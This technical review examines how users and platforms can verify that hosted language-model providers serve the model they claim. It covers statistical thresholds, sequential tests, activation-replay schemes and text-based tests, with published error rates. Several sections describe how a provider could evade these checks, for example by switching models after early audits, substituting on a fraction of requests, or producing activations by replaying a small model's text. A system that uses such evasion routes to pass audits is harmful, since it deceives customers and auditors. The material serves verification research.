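|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 67% |
| 1% | 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 96% | 99.8% |

If one provider in 1,000 cheats and the test has a type-I error rate of 1%, the platform will accuse about ten honest providers for every dishonest one it catches. Setting τ = 0.5 lowers that rate to 0.05%, even with r = 0.1, and makes most accusations correct.

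The real share of dishonest providers is uncertain and depends on the market. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite a study in which 45.8% of the services sold by unofficial resellers failed an identity check. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested whether resellers applied the reasoning effort customers had paid for, and could not confirm it in 20 of 89 audits. Some honest providers may have failed these checks, so neither figure measures the share of dishonest ones. Both figures also come from resellers, and providers on a platform that checks them may cheat less.

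The table uses only the fact that the batch failed. A user who knows the number of failures should instead multiply the prior odds of honesty by the likelihood ratio for that count, because a batch that barely fails a strict rule can still be evidence of honesty.

### Stopping when two results agree

A user can save prompts by checking results as they arrive, but applying an ordinary batch rule this way wrongly rejects more honest providers. For example, suppose a rule rejects a provider when fewer than 85% of responses pass. With 30 independent prompts and one decision at the end, it wrongly rejects 0.22% of honest providers. If the user instead applies it after every response and stops at the first violation, any failure among the first six prompts leads to rejection, and this alone rejects 17% of honest providers.

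Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, solves this problem. The user starts with a likelihood ratio L (honest over dishonest) of 1 and updates it after every response. With SVIP's rates, each pass multiplies L by 119.6 and each failure divides L by 31.7. For error rates of 0.1%, the user accepts the provider when L reaches 0.999/0.001 = 999 and rejects it when L falls to 1/999.

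| First results | L | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, pass | 14,302 | Accept |
| Fail, fail | 1/1,004 | Reject |
| One of each | 3.8 | Continue |
| One of each, then pass, pass | 54,000 | Accept |
| One of each, then three failures | 1/8,400 | Reject |

Two matching results are therefore enough to decide, and the first two match for 94% of honest providers and 98% of dishonest ones. The test uses about 2.1 prompts on average. Its exact type-I error is 0.098%, and nearly all of that comes from providers that fail the first two prompts. Its type-II error is 0.007%.

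The limits hold because every sequence of results that ends in acceptance is at least 999 times as probable from an honest provider as from a dishonest one. With an honest provider, the probabilities of these sequences add up to at most 1, so a dishonest provider is accepted with probability at most 1/999. The same reasoning applies to rejection.

Such a short test offers little protection against wrong assumptions. On the questions where honest responses fail 13.18% of the time, 1.7% of honest providers would fail the first two prompts, which is 17 times the intended error rate. If failures have a correlation of r = 0.1 and occur at the usual rate q, an honest provider would fail the first two prompts with probability q² + rq(1 − q), or 0.4%. A provider that substitutes another model on 10% of prompts would pass the first two 76% of the time, and the user would declare it honest.

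A provider could also run the right model for a new customer's first few prompts and switch afterwards. Catching this requires continued testing.

### Evidence that stays valid whenever the user stops

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that the user can check at any time, without deciding in advance when to stop. It works like a series of bets that the provider is dishonest. The user starts with one imaginary dollar and bets on each result before seeing it, at odds that don't favor the user if the provider is honest. A large balance is then evidence of dishonesty.

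Suppose the user assumes only that an honest response passes with a probability of at least 85%, whatever happened before it. One suitable bet compares this with a pass rate of 50%:

- After a pass, the user multiplies the balance by 0.50/0.85 = 0.59.
- After a failure, the user multiplies it by 0.50/0.15 = 3.33.

If the pass rate is 85%, the expected multiplier is 0.85 × 0.59 + 0.15 × 3.33 = 1, so the balance stays the same on average. If the pass rate is higher, the balance shrinks on average.

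By Ville's inequality, a bettor who starts such a game with $1 has a probability of at most α of ever reaching $1/α. If the bettor reached $1,000 more than 0.1% of the time, stopping there would leave them with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a game that doesn't favor the bettor. The user can therefore reject the provider when the balance reaches $1,000, and the type-I error rate will be at most 0.1% no matter how many results the user looks at.

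Six failures in a row raise the balance to 1,372, so six prompts are usually enough for Llama-2-7B. This is four more than Wald's test needs, because this test allows for an honest failure rate of up to 15%. Detecting a substitute that passes half the time takes about 21 prompts on average.

Correlated errors can still invalidate the guarantee. In the beta-binomial model with r = 0.1, an honest response has a 13% chance of failing after one earlier failure and a 21% chance after two. Because 21% exceeds the 15% limit, the user would have to assume a lower honest pass rate or spread the prompts over more secrets.

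The best bet depends on how the provider cheats. Suppose honest responses pass 96.87% of the time and the user suspects 10% substitution. If the user bets on a pass rate of 87.3%, the balance takes about 53 prompts on average to reach $100, the threshold for a type-I error of 1%. The fixed batch for the same problem needed 151 prompts to keep both errors at 1%. A user who doesn't know which bet is best can divide the starting dollar among several and add up the balances.

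SWAP, the reasoning-effort audit by Zhang, Zhang and Liu, divides the money this way too, but its null hypothesis is that the provider cheats. The auditor sends each problem twice in random order, once at the effort level paid for and once at a lower one. If the provider treats both requests the same, either answer is equally likely to be better, so betting on the paid one gains nothing on average. The auditor certifies the provider when the balance reaches 20. In a controlled test, this certified 3.7% of dishonest services, within the 5% limit. Failing to be certified doesn't prove that a provider is dishonest, just as a low balance in the SVIP version doesn't prove honesty.

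For daily monitoring, one continuing e-process per provider can replace a new test every day. With 1,000 providers, accusing a provider only when its e-process reaches 100,000 keeps the chance of ever accusing any honest one below 1%, by the Bonferroni correction. Ten failures in a row are enough to reach that threshold.

A long honest record also makes a later switch harder to detect. After 100 passes the balance is almost zero, and a provider that then switches to Llama-2-7B would have to fail about 44 times to bring it back to $1. The user can avoid this by setting aside part of the dollar at the start for bets that begin on later dates. Each part starts smaller and takes slightly longer to reach the limit, but the guarantee for the total is unchanged.

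Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared an e-process with Wald's test for IRIS, using 2,000 simulated series of up to 200 queries and a 5% limit on type-I error. The specified model was the 8-billion-weight Qwen3:

| What the provider ran | Average queries before the e-process stopped: 30% of requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 of another size | 28 | 8 |
| A distinct model | 68 | 17 |

With 30% substitution, the e-process detected both substitutes more than 99% of the time. When only the sampling temperature (which controls the randomness of the output) differed, it stopped in 0.95% of series. For honest providers, the type-I error was 0.45% for the e-process and 2.35% for Wald's test, both below the 5% limit.

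The main version of IRIS sets the number of queries in advance, so the client knows the price before the audit begins and can contest the plan. This makes a fixed batch suitable for a one-off audit, while an e-process is better for a platform that keeps checking the same providers.

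## How do methods that recompute the activations set their thresholds?

SVIP compares the provider's data with a label that the user calculates from the prompt. The main alternative is replay, in which a verifier who has the specified model's weights runs the model again on the same text and compares the resulting activations with those the provider reported. Replay needs no trained extractor or secret, and it checks the answer as well as the prompt.

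Recomputing the activations requires hardware that can run the specified model, so the verifier will usually be a platform or an auditor. This replay is much faster than generating the answer, because the model can process the finished text in parallel. In *VeriLLM*'s tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, generating 128 tokens from a 512-token prompt took 1,278 milliseconds, and the replay took 33.

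An honest provider's activations usually differ slightly from the verifier's because computers don't calculate exactly. A difference alone doesn't prove that something has changed, so replay methods need a threshold too.

### Why two honest runs differ

A processor rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.00 + 0.004 to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

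A large model adds up thousands of products for each activation. Graphics processors (GPUs) split these sums into parts and work on the parts simultaneously. The way they split them depends on several things:

- the type of GPU, and how many GPUs share the model
- the kernels, which are the low-level routines that do the arithmetic
- how many requests the server processes together (its own batch, which is unrelated to the user's batch of test prompts)
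- whether the model is reading a text in parallel or writing it token by token

The differences can be large. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that switching between two versions of Nvidia's CUDA software changed the hidden representations of Qwen2.5-7B by 1% to 5%. Of the factors tested, numerical precision had the largest effect, followed by the attention software and then the type of GPU. The server's batch size mattered less.

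The threshold therefore has to separate harmless noise from changes the user cares about, such as compression, even though both shift the activations in much the same way. An honest provider's failures in SVIP depend largely on the prompt, so a few are normal, but in replay they depend on the provider's machines, which may be the same for every response. If the threshold is too strict for those machines, an honest provider could fail almost every time, and sending more prompts would only make the wrong verdict look more certain. To prevent this, the calibration set has to include the machines and software that honest providers use. Setting the threshold at a percentile of the results from many prompts on one machine isn't enough.

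### TOPLOC: three fixed limits

For Llama-3.1-8B, the last layer produces 4,096 numbers per token, or 131,072 for 32 tokens. *TOPLOC* keeps only the 128 largest of them. The provider encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, a formula that returns the matching value when the verifier enters one of the 128 positions. The polynomial takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, while all 131,072 numbers would take 262 kilobytes.

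The verifier recomputes the activations for the text, finds the 128 largest values, and evaluates the provider's polynomial at the same positions. It then compares the exponents and mantissas of each pair of numbers. In the usual 16-bit format, bf16, a number's exponent gives the nearest power of two below it, and its mantissa gives its place among 128 equal steps up to the next power. For example, 5.0 is 32 steps above 4 and 5.25 is 40 steps above, so they have the same exponent and their mantissas differ by 8.

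A response passes if it stays within three limits:

- The exponents differ for at most 90 of the 128 values.
- Where the exponents agree, the mantissas differ by at most 10 steps on average.
- The median mantissa difference is at most 8 steps.

The first limit looks very loose, since it allows 70% of the exponents to differ. But noise can change which values are among the 128 largest, and the polynomial returns a meaningless number for any position the provider left out. A very different model has most of its largest values in other positions, so nearly all the exponents should differ. (A meaningless number has the right exponent only about once in 256 tries.)

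The mantissa limits are stricter. A difference of 10 steps is 4% to 8% of the value, depending on where the value lies between two powers of two.

Ong and colleagues tested these limits with 2,000 prompts. Every honest run stayed within the limits, even on different GPUs and with different arithmetic orders, and every change of model, prompt or precision they tried broke at least one of them. By the rule of three, 2,000 independent honest responses without a failure would put the false negative rate below about 0.15%. That bound applies only to setups like those tested, which included only a few machines.

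The version of *TOPLOC* published at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025 reports the same proof size and again no errors.

The same three limits apply to every model in bf16, so the verifier doesn't have to calibrate anything. But limits loose enough to accept the noisiest honest setup can also let small changes pass in a less noisy one. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the margin is small for FP8, an 8-bit number format. Karvonen and colleagues say the single threshold fails to detect minor changes such as quantization.

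The problem is more with TOPLOC's thresholds than with its measurements. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit compression from a few tokens when they fitted a separate threshold for each model to the same measurements.

### VeriLLM: four tolerances

*VeriLLM* also compares exponents and mantissas, but uses ordinary activations instead of only the largest ones. An honest run has to meet four conditions:

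- Fewer than 5% of the exponents differ.
- Where they differ, more than 75% of the mantissas differ by a lot.
- Where they agree, more than 80% of the mantissas differ only a little.
- The average difference lies between −0.01 and 0.01.

The second condition makes sense for values near a power of two. The number 3.98 is 127 steps above 2, and 4.03 is one step above 4. Harmless noise can turn one into the other, which changes the exponent and moves the mantissa almost as far as possible. If a value doubles, its exponent changes but its mantissa stays the same.

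In the published comparisons, honest runs on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090 had different exponents for 2.9% of 1,024 values. With a quantized copy of the model, 16.6% of exponents differed. The honest pair came much closer to failing the third condition, which requires at least 80% of the mantissa differences to be small, because only 80.8% were.

A sensitivity test varied one limit at a time. These are the results for the exponent limit:

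| Largest share of exponents that may differ | Honest runs that fail | Attacks that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.2% | 0.03% |
| 3% | 2.3% | 0.08% |
| 5% (chosen) | 1.9% | 0.15% |
| 8% | 1.5% | 0.28% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.41% |

Doubling the chosen limit would let only one more honest run in 200 pass, so most of the honest runs still rejected must fail because of the other three conditions.

A false negative rate of 1.9% is fairly high for a system that can fine a provider after a rejection. Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.1% as an example of how rarely honest runs should fail. If failures were independent, an honest provider would have a 44% chance of failing at least one of 30 checks. A rejected provider can request a second, larger group of verifiers, but that helps only if the new verifiers' machines produce results closer to its own. The published tests also cover only one 7-billion-weight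 model, so the tolerances may not suit others.

### Activation-DiFR: a threshold for each model

Activation-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in November 2025, compresses the activations in a way that preserves distances. It has four steps:

1. The provider and the verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix P, with k rows and as many columns as the activation vector has numbers, D.
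2. For each token it reports, the provider multiplies its activation vector a by P and sends the result, f = Pa, which contains only k numbers.
3. The verifier replays the text, gets its own vector â, and calculates f̂ = Pâ.
4. The score for the token is the Euclidean distance ‖f − f̂‖. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

A random projection shrinks all distances by about the same factor, √(k/D), so the verifier can still tell harmless noise from real changes after compression. Reducing 4,096 numbers to 32 makes distances about 11 times smaller. Individual distances typically deviate from this by about 12%, but averaging over tokens reduces the effect of these deviations.

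To calibrate the threshold, Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs from several setups they considered honest. These included Nvidia A100 and H200 GPUs, models running on one GPU or split across four, and two programs for running models (vLLM and HuggingFace Transformers). Each setup produced about a million tokens from 2,000 prompts. They used half the data for fitting and half for testing.

They report accuracy as AUC, the area under the ROC curve. Over the whole curve, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch gets a worse score than a randomly chosen honest one. Because false accusations are harmful, they count only the part of the curve where at most 1% of honest batches are flagged, which is a type-I error of at most 1% in the terms used for SVIP. The resulting AUC reflects how many faulty batches the check catches within that limit, with 0.5 still meaning guessing and 1 meaning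 perfect separation.

Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 from as few as two tokens, though it needed about four for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers' text-based method needed up to 300 tokens. Activations are more informative because they differ even when the original and compressed models choose the same token.

A subtler change is to compress only the KV cache, the stored results for earlier tokens that a model reuses as it generates text. The next table shows how much data the provider had to send for the verifier to detect 8-bit compression of the cache with an AUC of at least 0.999. The verifier used an H200 in every case.

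| Model | Provider's GPU | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC data with a fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | H200 | 0.31 bytes per token | 0.63 bytes per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | H200 | 0.28 bytes per token | 0.56 bytes per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | A100 | 7.25 bytes per token | 32 bytes per token |

(The averages can be below one byte because the provider reports only some of the tokens.)

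Detecting the same fault in the same model took 26 times as much data when the provider used a different GPU from the one used for the replay. A platform that knows which hardware a provider uses could therefore test with much less data by replaying on the same type.

### Which differences count as honest?

Tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B showed a problem with pooling. When the model ran in HuggingFace Transformers instead of vLLM, its token scores differed from the reference about as much as those of a vLLM run with a compressed KV cache. The HuggingFace runs used no compression and had the right weights at the right precision, and the researchers had copied vLLM's sampling procedure.

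If the verifier includes these runs in the honest pool, it has to raise the threshold, and a provider that compresses its cache to save memory is likely to pass. If the verifier leaves them out, a provider that uses HuggingFace may fail despite running the right model. Karvonen and colleagues left them out of the main results because they considered differences as large as those from cache compression too large to treat as noise. They say the user has to decide which differences are acceptable.

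Removing the HuggingFace setups from the pool was reasonable, but the researchers did it after seeing the scores, and it affects what a 1% type-I error means. The figure is the share of batches flagged among the remaining setups. A provider that uses HuggingFace might be flagged far more often, and the published rate would not count this as an error.

Karvonen and colleagues also suggest a simpler method. The verifier keeps one reference setup, introduces a small change such as 8-bit cache compression, and accepts any deviation up to that size. A platform can publish this threshold in advance as an explicit policy, so providers would know that a compressed cache is allowed and a 4-bit model is not. But an honest setup noisier than the chosen change would still fail.

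### Committing before the audit

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, which Ziyang Liu published in April 2026, addresses a different weakness. If a provider can tell when someone is checking, it can use the specified model for the check and a substitute for the customer. Liu's protocol makes the provider commit itself before it learns what the verifier will look at:

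1. While answering, the provider passes the activations of a middle layer through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a large set of features, most of them zero. It keeps the 32 strongest features for each token.
2. It combines these records into a 32-byte code, the root of a Merkle tree, and publishes the code with the answer. Changing any record afterwards would change the code.
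3. The verifier picks random tokens, and the provider reveals their features along with proof that they match the code.
4. The verifier compares the features with stored averages for 96 reference prompts.

The comparison uses a z-score, which measures each difference in units of normal variation. For one reference prompt, with average μ and standard deviation σ for each feature, the score is

z = the average of |f − μ|/σ over the prompt's 32 strongest features

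The verifier averages this over the reference prompts and rejects if the result exceeds a threshold. The values of σ come from honest runs with different number formats, kernels and token positions, so features that vary a lot between machines get less weight.

Dividing by σ is risky when there are too few calibration runs. Liu first calibrated Gemma-2-2B on eight setups, and some features hardly varied among them, so their σ was close to zero. New honest runs then scored about 58 at some positions. After recalibration on 32 setups, the highest score from an honest run was 1.09.

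The threshold for Qwen3-1.7B needed a correction as well:

| Honest runs | Number | Median score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 64 | 0.67 | 1.12 |
| Later set, first kernel | 24 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| Later set, second kernel | 24 | 1.00 | 1.51 |

After the first set of runs, the threshold was 1.13, and none of the 64 honest runs had exceeded it. If those runs were independent, the false negative rate would be below 4.6% with 95% confidence. But 24 of the 48 later honest runs scored above 1.13 and would have failed. The two kernels had similar medians, and most of the increase in scores came with a new set of random seeds. Liu then raised the threshold to 1.509, the highest score among all 112 runs.

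The new threshold has the same weakness. Its upper limit of 2.64% for the false negative rate assumes 112 independent runs, but the first set consists of groups of four token positions from the same setup, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.88. If the later runs are similar, the design effect is about 3.6, so the 112 runs are equivalent to roughly 31 independent ones and the upper limit is about 9%. Another change of seeds or hardware could raise the false negative rate further, as the first change did.

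The scoring rule also has a problem. Liu calculates that nobody could invent 32 features for a token and score below 44.24 against all 96 reference prompts. But the calculation applies to any 32 features, including genuine ones, so honest runs' scores below 1.51 must have come from a different comparison. Presumably each honest run was compared only with the reference prompt it was processing. In that case, a cheating provider that recognized the prompt could copy the published averages and score close to zero. It is also unclear how the rule would judge a customer's own prompt, for which no averages exist.

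Liu objects that SVIP can check a different computation from the one that served the user. This objection is stronger than the experiment that supports it. Liu describes SVIP as requesting its data after the answer, whereas in the protocol by Sun and colleagues the data arrives with the answer. The objection still holds because SVIP checks only how the provider processed the prompt.

In the experiment, an SVIP-style check accepted all 11 cheating providers, and Liu's protocol rejected all 11. But the two tests weren't equivalent, because the providers ran the specified model to produce the data for the SVIP-style check but committed to the substitute's features under Liu's protocol. Liu acknowledges that a provider that ran the specified model for the commitment would pass this protocol too. The commitment prevents a provider from changing its data after learning which tokens the verifier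 will inspect, but it doesn't prove that the committed data came from the model that wrote the answer.

### Could the threshold disappear?

Cankaya argues that most of the noise is deterministic. Running the same model on the same input under the same conditions gave results identical to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type from different hosting companies. Results differ between setups because the additions happen in a different order, which a verifier that knows the setup can reproduce.

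The provider would have to record five things:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format it used
- how it divided the model among GPUs
- the versions of its software and any custom kernels
- how many requests it processed together at each step

Only the last item changes from moment to moment, and it is a single whole number per step. (If the server mixes reading and writing in one step, the provider also has to record which requests were doing which, and their lengths.)

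The verifier doesn't need the same GPU as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. On a 4,000-token text, it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values for one attention block of Qwen3-4B.

The check would then need no tolerance. The provider could send a short cryptographic hash of one late activation vector, and the response would pass only if the verifier calculated the same hash. An honest provider with correct records would always pass, while a compressed copy of the model would almost certainly fail, because changing even one bit of the vector changes the hash.

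Some kernels are exceptions because they add the parts of a sum in whatever order they finish, which is unpredictable. Cankaya found this only in certain kernels for models compressed to whole numbers. Qwen3-8B's results varied between runs with one kernel for such models but not with another. The emulator covers only Nvidia GPUs and has not been extended to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most of the largest open-weight models. Repeated runs of several mixture-of-experts models on real GPUs matched exactly.

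If an honest provider fails to record a software update, exact matching could make all of its responses fail, whereas a check with a tolerance might fail only slightly more of them than before. A sensible response to a mismatch would be to ask the provider to correct its records, then repeat the check before making any accusation. A dishonest provider couldn't easily exploit this second chance, since no list of software versions makes Llama-2-7B produce Llama-3.1-70B's activations.

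Requiring identical bits would also make replay slower. A verifier usually processes the whole text in parallel, but this adds numbers in a different order from generating the text one token at a time. To reproduce the bits exactly, the verifier has to follow the provider's steps token by token or imitate their rounding in software. Cankaya therefore proposes checking a random sample of requests. If 0.1% of records are false, testing 3,200 requests gives a 96% chance of finding at least one.

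Providers could instead use kernels that add numbers in the same order however many requests they process together. An earlier set of such kernels reduced a server's throughput by about 20%. Cankaya reports that DeepSeek, which developed its own for its V4 model, describes the slowdown as minimal. Such kernels remove the need to record the number of requests, but the GPU and software still have to match.

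### Matching activations don't identify the author

Recomputing the activations can't show which model wrote the text, whether the check allows a tolerance or requires an exact match. The provider can use Llama-2-7B to write an answer and then run that answer through Llama-3.1-70B to get genuine activations. A match shows only that the text and the activations are consistent.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore call such a check a proof of "reconstructability" instead of "generation authenticity". Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC has the same gap.

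A provider can save computing time by writing the answer with a smaller model and only reading it with the specified one, because a model often reads three to five times as fast as it writes. If the smaller model needs a tenth of the larger one's computing time to write the answer, the two steps together take 30% to 43% of the computing time of honest generation. The provider saves no memory, because it still has to run the specified model. Karvonen and colleagues argue that it saves no computation either and so gains nothing by cheating.

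Liu measured a much smaller saving of 3%, but on a single consumer GPU, with a specified model of 1.7 billion weights and answers of 96 tokens. Neither figure establishes the saving for a 70-billion-weight model on a busy server, but the estimate of more than half is enough reason not to rely on cost alone.

Exact replay might make it harder for a provider to generate an answer with a small model and then get the activations by running that answer through the large one. Processing the text in parallel produces different rounding errors from generating it token by token, so the activations would often not match. The provider would have to feed the answer through the large model one token at a time, which takes nearly as much compute as honest generation, or develop software that imitates the rounding.

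A more direct remedy is to check the provider's choice of tokens as well. VeriLLM recalculates the specified model's most likely next token and compares it with the token the provider reported. This works if the provider always picks the most likely token. If the provider samples at random, an honest answer will often contain less likely tokens, and the verifier needs the random numbers used to choose them. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend combining Activation-DiFR with a token test that uses a shared random seed.

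*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a system that already combines such checks. Its developers trained a reasoning model on text generated on strangers' computers. The strangers were rewarded for valid work and penalized for invalid work. Validators used TOPLOC to check the computation and separate checks for the sampling and the data. They could test a random selection of the work because the strangers didn't know which pieces would be checked.

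## What can be decided from the text alone?

Most hosted services return only text, so a user can't run SVIP or a replay check on them. The text classifier that Sun and colleagues trained for Llama-2-13B had a false negative rate of 36.1% and a false positive rate of 58.9%, compared with 4.41% and at most 2.44% for SVIP.

Pooling many responses could make even this classifier usable. By the normal formula given earlier, about 2,000 prompts would be enough to judge a provider with each error rate at 1%, compared with three for SVIP. But reducing each text to a pass or a fail discards most of the evidence, and tests designed for a whole batch of text need far fewer prompts.

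### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of text, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the model. In the main experiments, each sample has 250 responses, about ten for each of 25 prompts. The prompts are fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model continues for up to 50 tokens.

The similarity of two responses to the same prompt is the number of positions where they have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

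MMD = (average similarity within the trusted pile) + (average similarity within the service's pile) − 2 × (average similarity between the piles)

If one model wrote both piles, all three averages should be about the same and the MMD close to zero. Suppose instead that two trusted responses agree in 12 positions on average, two responses from the service agree in 14, and one of each agree in 9. The MMD is then 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. (Gao and colleagues rescale the similarities, which doesn't affect the verdict.)

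To judge whether an MMD is unusually large, the auditor can draw both piles from the trusted copy 1,000 times and calculate the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of these values that are at least as large as the one observed, and the auditor rejects the provider if the p-value is below 5%. Mixing the two real piles, splitting them at random, and recalculating the MMD takes less computation. If one model wrote everything, it shouldn't matter which pile a text came from.

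With ten responses per prompt, the test detected compression or a watermark with a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected every swap between models of different families, but when Llama-3.1-8B replaced Llama-3.1-70B, it detected the swap only 75% of the time.

These figures apply to a provider that substitutes on every prompt. Cai and colleagues also mixed responses from an 8-bit copy with genuine ones. When 20% of the responses came from the copy, the test's power fell to about 5%, which is also the rate at which it rejects honest providers.

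### The rank-based uniformity test

The rank-based uniformity test (RUT), by Zhu and colleagues, uses each prompt only once, so its requests look more like ordinary traffic. It has four steps:

1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the service and gets one response to each. A local copy of the specified model answers every prompt 100 times.
2. The local copy scores every response. For each token, it ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least likely and looks up the token's place. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
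3. For each prompt, the auditor calculates r, the share of the 100 local responses that score lower than the service's response. (Random numbers break ties.)
4. The auditor tests whether the 100 values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the specified model, its response comes from the same distribution as the local responses, so it is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. A weaker model tends to produce tokens to which the local copy assigns low probability, which pushes r toward 1.

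The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With the n values sorted from smallest to largest, it is

ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Each term compares a sorted value with the place it would have if the values were evenly spaced. The p-value comes from the known distribution of ω² for uniform random numbers. For 100 prompts, the test rejects at the 5% level when ω² exceeds about 0.46, which happens when the values are typically about seven percentage points from those places.

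Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests using 100 service responses for each. The percentages below average the power over every substitution share from 0% to 100%, so a test that could not detect substitution would score about 5%.

| What the provider does | RUT | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B | 39% | 21% |
| Runs a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B | 59% | 50% |
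| Runs a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 63% |
| Runs an 8-bit copy of one of these models | 5% to 13% | 4% to 16% |
| Adds a hidden prompt that removes the model's restrictions | 86% to 90% | 75% to 82% |

RUT is usually better, but neither test detects 8-bit compression reliably. RUT also requires 10,000 local responses for each audit, which take the auditor computing time but incur no service fees.

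### Honest providers are not identical

The detection of a hidden prompt in the last row of the table is useful if the prompt is malicious. But many honest providers also put a system prompt before the user's text, and a test that detects a malicious prompt will probably detect an honest one too. Both tests have the null hypothesis that the service's text follows exactly the same distribution as the trusted copy's. An honest provider can violate this through its system prompt, sampling settings or hardware.

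Even trivial differences in formatting or hardware can raise the rejection rate. Model equality testing rejected a Mistral-7B service in every trial because its interface left out the space at the start of each response. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%. Moving a model from one type of Nvidia GPU to another gave rejection rates of 8% to 14% for model equality testing and 6% to 9% for RUT, compared with the intended 5%.

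A composite null hypothesis allows for such differences. The hypothesis is that the provider runs the specified model in one of a set of legitimate configurations, and the test may reject it only if none of them fits. In their audit of 31 commercial Llama services, Gao and colleagues used two configurations, the model at 32-bit and at 16-bit precision. They tested each service against both and rejected it only if both p-values were below 1%.

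This rule needs no correction for testing twice. If the provider runs the 16-bit version, the chance that both tests reject it can't exceed the chance that the 16-bit test does, which is at most 1%. The same argument works for any number of configurations, but each one added gives a dishonest provider another way to pass.

The 11 services that failed this audit differed from two configurations, and a system prompt or different sampling settings could explain some of the failures. Perplexity's services failed every test. Its Llama-3-8B was as far from the original as GPT-3.5-Turbo, and its responses seemed less varied. A service that ignored the requested temperature could produce less varied text even with the right weights.

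*One Token Is Enough* found similar variation with a much simpler test, which asks for one-word answers such as a random number or a color. About 120 questions are enough to verify a model with both error rates at 10.6%, if the reference answers come from the same mix of providers. When the reference answers came from a different provider, the test's AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880.

### AgentProv: which tool does the model choose?

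*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a system prompt alone affects these tests. It tested each of five small open-weight models with three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. The weights stayed the same, so the model was the one requested in all 15 combinations.

Their own test ignores the wording of the response. It gives the model a task and several tools that would work equally well, such as four calendar functions with different names, and records which one the model calls. Models have stable preferences among such tools. The auditor repeats 20 tasks 50 times each, calculates how often the service and a trusted copy choose each tool, and adds up the squared differences. The auditor then calculates the p-value by random reshuffling, as in model equality testing.

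| Test | Service responses | Honest models rejected, no system prompt | Honest models rejected, system prompt added | Pairs of different models told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 1,250 | 0 of 36 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 630 of 630 |
| RUT | 100 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 15 (53%) | 630 of 630 |
| AgentProv | 1,000 | 0 of 36 | 1 of 15 (7%) | 630 of 630 |

All three tests tell models apart very well, but two of them reject about half or more of the genuine models when there is a system prompt. With just the single space, model equality testing rejected three of the five.

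The 7% is imprecise because it comes from only fifteen cases. Even if the cases are independent, its 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 32%. With a longer prompt that included instructions for calling tools, AgentProv rejected two of six honest models, so a system prompt can change tool choices as well. It still rejected fewer than model equality testing, which rejected four, and RUT, which rejected all six.

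AgentProv also works for closed models, because the developer's own service can act as the trusted copy. Nine OpenAI models resold through OpenRouter all matched the originals.

The test's main weakness is that it can miss partial substitution. In two experiments with OpenAI models, it stopped rejecting the service once half of the requests went to the genuine model, and in one of them it stopped at 40%. A provider could therefore use a different model for half of its requests and still pass, much as it could with SVIP at τ = 0.5.

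The same study describes a simple way to find hidden prompts. Many services report how many input tokens they processed, and the auditor can compare that number with the token count of the prompt it sent. Of 75 services on OpenRouter, 44% did not match the official format. Only nine of them had a constant surplus that pointed to added text, and for five of those the surplus was a single token.

### API-TAIL: counting the odd responses

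*API-TAIL* (October 2026) tests for partial substitution against a much larger composite null. It relies on the fact that a provider's settings usually affect the whole batch, while occasional substitution affects only some responses.

A local copy of the specified model first reads each response and calculates how surprising every token is, as minus the logarithm of its probability. It also calculates how surprising a token chosen at that point should be on average, and how much this should vary. The score for the whole response is

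z = (total surprise − expected surprise)/standard deviation

If the expected total for a response is 40, the standard deviation is 6 and the actual total is 61, then z is 3.5.

If an honest provider samples at a lower temperature than the auditor assumes, its text will be less surprising than expected and all its scores will be too low. The auditor corrects for this by trying every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. A few substituted responses barely affect this choice. In one test, substituting 10% of the responses moved the fitted temperature only from 0.50 to 0.57. Without this correction, the test's power fell to zero in three of the four combinations of model and response length.

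Finally, the auditor counts the responses with z above 3 and rejects the provider if there are too many. If the scores followed a normal distribution, an honest batch of 200 would average 0.27 such responses. The actual limits allow between five and eight, because they come from the simulated honest configurations described earlier.

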